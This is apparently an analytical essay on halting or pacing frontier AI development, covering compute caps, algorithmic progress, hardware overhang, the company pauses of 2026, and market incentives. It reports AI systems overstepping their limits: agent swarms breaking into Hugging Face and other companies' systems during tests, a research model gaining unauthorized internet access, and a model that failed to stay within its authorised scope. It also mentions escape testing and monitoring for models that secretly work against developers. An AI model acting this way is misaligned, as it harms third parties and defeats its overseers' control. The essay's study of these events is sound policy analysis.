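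The five developments in the first column all concern knowledge or software. Researchers can't unlearn a better method, and a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett notes that the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard disk, and that developers routinely make many copies during training.

He also stresses that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can therefore police training by watching only large data centres. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, they would have to watch small groups of chips as well, and even that might not be enough. So the halt has to come before anyone trains such a model.

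How early that is depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that would, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing model meets this definition. But in January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models and might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If that much help with AI research is enough to qualify, Barnett's window may close sooner than his paper assumes.

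The ratings are Barnett's judgements, which he has no way of measuring, and some may be too optimistic. For example, he rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, but says elsewhere in the paper that it might be irreversible in practice. He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so governments may recognise one only after passing it.

He therefore recommends steps that impose relatively little burden now. Governments could find out where the chips are, keep the supply chain concentrated, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also fund research on monitoring, require AI companies to report on what their models can do, and exchange information with rivals. None of this would stop anyone from developing AI. A government that never wanted a halt could still use most of these measures, if only to enforce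 its export controls.

### How better algorithms weaken a cap

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability, because they find better algorithms and better data. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models as time goes on. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall by a total factor F is:

years = log F / log r

A 1,000-fold fall in the chips needed to train a given model is a useful benchmark, because a model that once took 16,000 chips would then take 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored data centre.

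Researchers disagree widely about r. Scher and colleagues use the standard estimate of a 3-fold fall each year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3-fold, using the prices customers pay to run models. Amodei guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6-fold when data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

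| Fall in compute needed each year | Source | Years until a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 6.3 |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 5.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.7 |

At 3-fold a year, the agreement would have about six years before it had to lower its limits drastically, which is long enough to be useful. At 60-fold, it would be at risk of failing before most countries had ratified it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists ten-fold or more as a possible rate, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

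The highest figure probably exaggerates the danger to a cap, because MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a level somebody has already reached. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would have reached the next level, so developers would have less to copy.

A cap on computing power might also slow improvements in algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of the measured progress comes from methods whose advantage grows with computing power. Without larger training runs, those methods would have brought much smaller gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and test the largest advances. If this is still true, researchers who can't do large training runs will find fewer good ideas.

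But progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7-fold on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could undermine the agreement with little warning. AI that did its own research could be an even greater threat to it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software so quickly that limits on hardware no longer matter.

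A cap on the size of training runs, without limits on research, would therefore slow AI down but not stop it. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If training runs grow at the same rate and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the two together give 7.8-fold growth a year. Freezing the size of training runs would leave only the improvement in algorithms, so the same progress would take about 1.9 times as long (log 7.8 / log 3). AI that was five years away would instead take a little over nine. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the same freeze would delay it only from five years to about six.

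Four extra years might be enough for advocates of pacing, but a halt of several decades would also require limits on research. If those limits held the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, a 1,000-fold fall would take 38 years. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a long halt work. The research limits are probably the hardest part of their proposal to enforce, since researchers can develop new ideas without using many chips.

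### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Some critics think a pause would make AI more dangerous. Chips would keep improving while nobody was allowed to use them for larger training runs. When the pause ended, developers could train much bigger models, and capabilities would increase suddenly. People call this stored-up computing power a "hardware overhang".

Nora Belrose made this case in *AI pause will likely backfire*. The campaign group PauseAI quotes her figures in *Mitigating pause failures*: if computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that people would expect the jump and might never dare to lift the pause.

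The jump after a pause would at most bring AI to where it would have been without the pause, but people would have had less time to get used to each new level of capability and deal with its problems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better it is to spread two years of progress over two years than to get it all at once at the end. Gradual progress is much better if safety researchers need the newest models to discover what goes wrong, but two years without progress are valuable too if researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models.

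AI might not catch up so quickly after a pause anyway. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would also reduce research, investment and the number of people entering the field, so better chips alone would not make up for the lost time. One reader replied that after three years of better chips, a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much computing power. That assumes a 4-fold improvement every year, whereas Belrose's own trend implies only a 2.3-fold improvement over all three years.

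Other technologies offer little support for the objection. Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) looked for cases in which progress leapt ahead after an interruption and found no clear one. Land speed records came closest, but the leap did not last and few people were trying to set them. A commenter at AI Impacts replied that progress in most technologies depends mainly on research into them, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is developing AI. This is a good reason not to rely much on the historical comparison.

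Governments could also design the pause to avoid a jump. PauseAI wants it to cover improvements in chips, and *We're not ready* describes an ideal pause that would also stop people from building more hardware. Governments could instead raise the cap in steps. On Belrose's trend, a dollar would buy four times as much computing power after a five-year pause. If governments then doubled the cap in each of the next two years, training runs would grow more slowly than the world's computing capacity grew in 2026.

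Better algorithms could cause a much bigger jump than better chips. If researchers kept working through a five-year pause and improved algorithms 3-fold a year, the total gain would be 243-fold. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause that stops only large training runs than against one that also limits research.

A gradual exit also requires governments to remain in control until the end. If the agreement collapsed, every country could immediately use the chips and methods it had accumulated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan lets countries keep their chips, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They chose the riskier plan because it lets people keep using existing AI, which makes the agreement easier to accept.

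### Is it impossible, or only impossible now?

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it soon. They may be too optimistic, because they want a halt and nobody has tried such an agreement. Barnett says the tools for monitoring chips must get beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by governments. But cruder methods would work for a while. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it. This would be a great loss, because people could no longer use existing AI, but it requires no new invention. A halt of a few years therefore looks technically possible, though a halt of several decades may not be, because nobody knows how to stop algorithms from improving for that long.

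The political obstacles are larger at present. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Governments with AI chips at secret military sites won't want rivals to inspect those sites. Barnett also cites a report by the campaign group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists in the United States now works on AI. Amodei worries that economic growth from building data centres ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. The more people rely on AI at work and at home, the greater the political risk for any politician who proposes a halt.

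Political obstacles can shrink quickly, though. In January 2026 Amodei complained that even the simplest measures were failing. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described policymakers as unusually open to action. He said this was mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI hacking could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and because the public had turned against unregulated AI.

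Amodei now wanted more than the transparency laws that Anthropic had supported until then. Independent testers would have to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He added that governments might need to go further if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, which could happen relatively soon.

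This was still far from a halt. Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead of China by forming a coalition that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Scher and colleagues want China to be a joint leader of their agreement. A coalition formed to win could make China less willing to accept inspections. But the tests, the power to block models and the tighter control of chips would all help a government that later wanted a halt.

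If Chinese companies are about six months behind, the American government could slow AI development without a treaty by making its own companies spend a few months on extra safety work, although they would lose much of their lead. A delay of several years would need China's agreement or much tighter chip controls, and a halt of decades would need nearly every country to cooperate.

Amodei gave three obstacles to a deal: authoritarian countries would refuse it, nobody could enforce it, and AI companies, with their money, would defeat even mild rules. These are much like the political problems Barnett rates as reversible, and a frightening accident or a new government could change any of them. But while they last, researchers keep improving algorithms, companies keep selling chips, and somebody may train a model that no one can withdraw. A long halt is politically impossible now. It is perhaps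 still technically possible, but it may not be by the time governments want one.

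## What did the pauses of 2026 show?

In 2026 the leading AI companies stopped parts of their own work for days or weeks, without waiting for a law or for each other, though AI development as a whole continued. Many people in the industry had thought such pauses nearly impossible. At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. If so, we would expect no leading company to stop while its rivals carried on, and any that tried to soon lose customers and investors. The second half of 2026 is a rough test of those predictions.

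### What stopped, and for how long

Early in the year, companies mostly held back finished models. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everybody, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The site is partisan and hostile to Amodei's proposals, so its account needs some caution. Fortune (2026) reports that American export controls then forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

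In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within days, more than 1,200 people had signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. In January, Amodei had seen much the same lack of tools as a reason not to try, but the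 signers wanted to start building them.

OpenAI first paused training in August. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and continued smaller ones to test its new safeguards, according to the Russian magazine Профиль (*OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*). OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models would add about 20% to the computing power the models used. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

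Some of Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies' systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By then OpenAI had made teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and had fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research,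 had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it looks like the most expensive decision of the year, because OpenAI gave up selling a nearly finished product. But GPT-6.2 followed that autumn, so customers missed only one version, though this may have added to the stall in OpenAI's revenue.

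### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He gave two reasons for wanting AI's capabilities to grow more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

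People had been calling for a pause since 2023, but Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment (whether they do what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

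This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out what else people could have done with the time. An extra year in 2023 would have been just as useful for tracking chips, training independent evaluators and writing laws. In July 2026, the employees complained that the world still lacked such tools.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He puts this step first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it, and he committed Anthropic to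 it immediately.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei would prefer regulation that covers every American frontier company, including the unwilling ones. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

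The last step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. The agreement might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep advanced chips from China, protect models better against theft, and stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models without permission.

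In January he had called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. By September he no longer made the claim about slowing it for the democracies, and wanted to gain a year or two. He explains the change mostly by saying that the danger is closer and the time more useful. He had not found a new way to enforce a deal with China, but the early steps don't need one. In January he had made an exception for a lead from chip controls that democracies could use for safety, and the early steps make that exception the main policy.

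Amodei's stated position on a halt has hardly changed. He still rejected one in *Part 2*, first of all because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before the democracies do. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is only a reason against America pausing alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part, and Amodei hasn't said. The answer matters because if Amodei would welcome such a pause, he disagrees with the people who want a halt mainly about diplomacy. If he wouldn't, he should explain why he is confident that anyone can build powerful AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no such explanation in the essay.

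### How the industry and governments responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports Altman's and Musk's replies and some of the pressure behind them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that week, warning that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier.

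Mark Zuckerberg rejected pacing. Freedom Bunker reported that he told the companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Meta had already policed itself in one case, delaying a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

President Trump refused to slow down because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing it as an attempt to keep China down and preserve an American monopoly. This reaction was predictable, since the plan asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips. Later that month the two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit what either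 side builds.

On 29 September, Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Nvidia had signed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. None of the pledges it describes would slow AI development. The pledges are all voluntary, and the accord signalled that there would be no regulation for now.

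The accord also relies heavily on AI evaluation, a young science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to tell from a test how a model will behave outside it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Even if evaluators can't reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they can still check whether a company kept its promises, which is most of what Amodei's plan requires of them.

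### Whom would pacing serve?

Many people suspected Amodei's motives because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and warning that its product was dangerously powerful also advertised the product's power. The suspicion predated the essay. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro had suggested a temporary slowdown, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus called a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of the share offering, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that Anthropic wanted the government to save people from Anthropic.

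Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful objection. He agrees that commercial pressure causes a race to the bottom, and says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation can change what is profitable. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei largely conceded this last point in *Part 2*, where he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and proposed a law.

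Another objection is that pacing would create a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies, while Anthropic could easily afford to comply. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators do carry this risk, because they cost a small company proportionally more. The objection is weaker against Amodei's proposed speed limit, under which the developer of a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days after it appears before using it to improve future models. The wait would mainly burden whichever company is ahead. Since the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, a rival could often catch up before the wait ended. A company that expected to stay ahead would therefore be giving something up by asking for this rule, though one that had fallen behind would gain from it.

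The magazine also points to METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a reason to read its reports closely, but they don't show that it has been lenient with Anthropic.

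By November, "cost-free" was no longer accurate, because Anthropic had let outsiders into the company and delayed its next model. One person on X argued that the model was late anyway and that Anthropic had presented the delay as a virtue. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, but the delay did not obviously help to sell the shares. Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus, where most companies would rather not announce a delay to their next product.

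### What happened to the promises

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, this worried people because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and the two already ran a joint business. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at an AI company should do the job. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least that much in AI safety over the period.

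In mid-October Anthropic made a more convincing appointment, giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk team. Under the terms reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator with this much access so far, and that evaluators on the lowest of three tiers still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

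OpenAI took longer and promised less. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. The six can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organizations are good choices but the terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the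 agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less.

Amodei has long argued that good practices spread because rivals feel pressure to match them, and Altman's pledge seemed to support this within a day. In practice, OpenAI adopted a weaker version, but it is still more than the company had before, and OpenAI had no obligation to adopt it.

The second and third steps of the plan made less progress. By 30 November Amodei's law was only an outline, published in *Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more broadly. It would let states go further than the federal government, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by carelessness. Anthropic adopted a short version of the speed limit on its own. For 14 days after it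 trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

### Did the frontier slow?

The table compares the pauses, and the waiting periods that Amodei proposed, with the seven-week median lead.

| Measure | Length | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | 14 days | 29% |
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 days | 22% |
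| Anthropic's delay of its next model | at least 42 days | at least 86% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | 14 days | 29% |
| The wait that Amodei wants in law | 60–90 days | 122–184% |

Every training pause with a known length was shorter than a typical lead, although Anthropic's delay may yet become longer. We would expect this if companies hold back only for as long as they can without being overtaken, but also if the repairs simply took two weeks. To tell which explanation is right, we would need a case in which a rival was about to pass a company that still had an unsolved problem.

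OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by 1.1 points a month, so a 25-day delay would set it back by about 0.9 points, well within the index's margin of error. Even if the pauses delayed OpenAI by their full length, the delay would be too small to detect in the scores. The actual delay was probably shorter, because some of OpenAI's training and research continued in August.

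Progress at the frontier as a whole seems to have sped up. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points in September and Claude Fable 5.2 174 in November. That rise of seven points in just over two months is about three times the earlier rate. One jump is weak evidence, and much of the work on a model released in November may predate the pauses, so any slowdown might not appear until 2027. But other companies kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, along with a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

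In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research, but outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If METR is right, Anthropic would have to stop improving its models for about half of each year to return to its old average pace, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

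The 14-day wait is smaller still. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He calls the assumption optimistic, and even 84 days overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Even if all progress stopped during the waits, it would take 26 generations to gain the one year that Amodei thinks would make a real difference, or four to six generations with the proposed legal wait.

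Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop at once, whatever its rivals do. Supporters call this approach SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and the writer Scott Alexander has opposed it. If a lone halt delayed the frontier only by weeks or a few months, most of its value would have to come from raising awareness. The events of 2026 offer some support for the hope that it would raise awareness, since the Hugging Face incident and a few resignations changed opinion a lot in one summer. But the other companies did not join OpenAI's short pauses.

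### Restraint without a shock

OpenAI stopped in August and September because its agents had done something alarming. Anthropic's delay is a better guide to whether companies will hold back when no incident prompts them to. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, from November to January, and said this was not a response to any incident. The delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Freedom Bunker says this pause will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

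Investors did not punish Anthropic for pausing. They paid a record sum for its shares three weeks after the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month. On the morning of Amodei's announcement, the price was up about 8%. A share price moves for many reasons, and these buyers already knew most of the news. Still, anyone who accepted a strong version of the market argument would have predicted that Anthropic couldn't afford to pause, least of all while it was selling shares to the public.

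The period was only relatively quiet, though. Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems that summer, its researchers were resigning publicly, and Amodei had just said publicly that everyone must slow down. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so it had a new, leading product to sell while it held back the next one. A company in that position loses much less by delaying than one that has fallen behind. OpenAI, with its revenue stalled and its computing bills growing, would find the same six-week delay much harder.

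Competition therefore didn't prevent restraint in 2026, but the companies held back briefly, mostly after incidents, and without a joint agreement. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If the security work is unfinished then and a rival has just taken the lead, Anthropic's decision will be better evidence of how market pressure affects restraint than any of the pauses so far.

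## Will markets deliver the benefits without help?

The commercial pressure that kept the pauses of 2026 short could also benefit the public, because companies in a hurry to sell AI have a strong reason to make it useful. The benefits-by-default claim relies on this. But companies have the most reason to make AI useful to people who can pay. A bank will pay for software that answers its customers' letters. Preventing a pandemic is hard to charge for, and most children who need a malaria vaccine have parents who can't afford one.

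### What an invention is worth and what its maker earns

An invention's private return is what its inventor earns from it, and its social return is what everybody gains from it, including the inventor. The social return is usually much larger. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation in the decades after the Second World War.

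He derived this figure from two others. Innovators at first keep about 7% of what their innovation is worth. That extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up, while everyone else continues to benefit. If people discount future gains at a yearly rate d, after allowing for growth, the innovator's share over all time is:

share = 7% × d / (d + 20%)

Nordhaus's 2.2% corresponds to a d of about 9%. Lowering d to 3% reduces the figure to 0.9%, because it gives more weight to the distant future, when the innovator's extra profit has gone. The estimate covers only profit above a normal return on investment, so it doesn't mean that inventors usually lose money.

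This supports the benefits-by-default claim, because if AI follows the usual pattern, users will get nearly all the gain from whatever companies build, however greedy the companies are. Investors sometimes expect companies to keep more. Between 1995 and 2000, "new economy" companies gained close to $6 trillion in value. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would make sense if they could keep 90% of the gains from a huge jump in productivity, but many of their shares then crashed.

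Companies can often collect only part of the value their inventions create, which discourages them from making some valuable things at all. Suppose a new test for infections would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $1 billion to society, but its maker could collect only 5% of that. The maker would lose $50 million, so no sensible company would develop it. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, cites research estimating that each dollar invested in innovation produces at least $4 in social benefits. If so, society probably invests too little in innovation overall, but we can't tell from an average which useful inventions are missing.

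### Who would pay for each benefit

The table sorts AI's promised benefits roughly by how well a market pays for them. The last column is a judgement.

| Benefit | Who pays | What holds delivery back | Will markets deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and office work | The companies and people who use it | Companies have to reorganise their work around it | Yes |
| Drugs for patients in rich countries | Insurers, governments and patients | Experiments, clinical trials and approval | Mostly, if a company can patent the drug |
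| Drugs for diseases of the poor | Donors, and governments with little money | Few buyers, weak health services | Rarely |
| Pandemic defence and other public goods | Governments, if anyone | People benefit whether or not they pay | No |
| Better government | Taxpayers, through officials | Slow purchasing, old computers, politics | The tools, but not the reforms |
| Fair distribution | Taxpayers | People disagree about what is fair, and the winners have influence | No |

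### Software and office work

Businesses buy AI for office work because they expect it to save them time or money, so nobody needs to subsidise it. If the benefits-by-default claim holds anywhere, it should hold here. So far, though, AI use has grown faster than the profits from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

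Flat profits don't necessarily mean that the agents are useless. If every insurer can process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to lower their premiums, which would pass the gain to customers, as Nordhaus's estimate would lead us to expect. But profits would also stay flat if the agents saved nothing, so output is a better measure of whether they help.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of the job, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Downloads are an imperfect measure of what users gain, since they miss software that companies write for themselves and fixes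 to programs people already have.

These results suggest that the benefits will come slowly, but they don't refute the claim that markets will deliver them without help. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors, because their owners first had to rearrange the machines and the work. The owners eventually did this without any special effort by governments or charities, because those who succeeded made money. The same will probably happen as offices adopt AI.

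### Drugs for patients who can pay

Amodei is most confident about medicine. He guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has people or laboratory robots carry them out, and invents new methods, rather than a program that only analyses other people's data. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

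He doesn't think that intelligence alone sets the pace. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks the same about intelligence, and lists five factors that can limit what more of it achieves:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
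- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very intelligent machine could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments are hard to change without harming or coercing anyone.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will make anything travel faster than light.

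He expects AI to eventually find ways around most of these limits, though not the physical laws. For example, it might develop experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals.

Clinical trials are a good test of Amodei's optimism. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, only 30% less. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large study to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that works really well needs a smaller trial and gets approval sooner. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. He expects future drugs to take about a year each, with many going through the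 process at once.

The COVID vaccines don't fit well with the claim that benefits arrive by default. The American government ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build up production without risking everything on the result. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, credits the speed to Operation Warp Speed, which combined these purchases with simpler regulation and help from across the government. Markets alone might also have produced the vaccines, but they would probably have taken longer than nine months.

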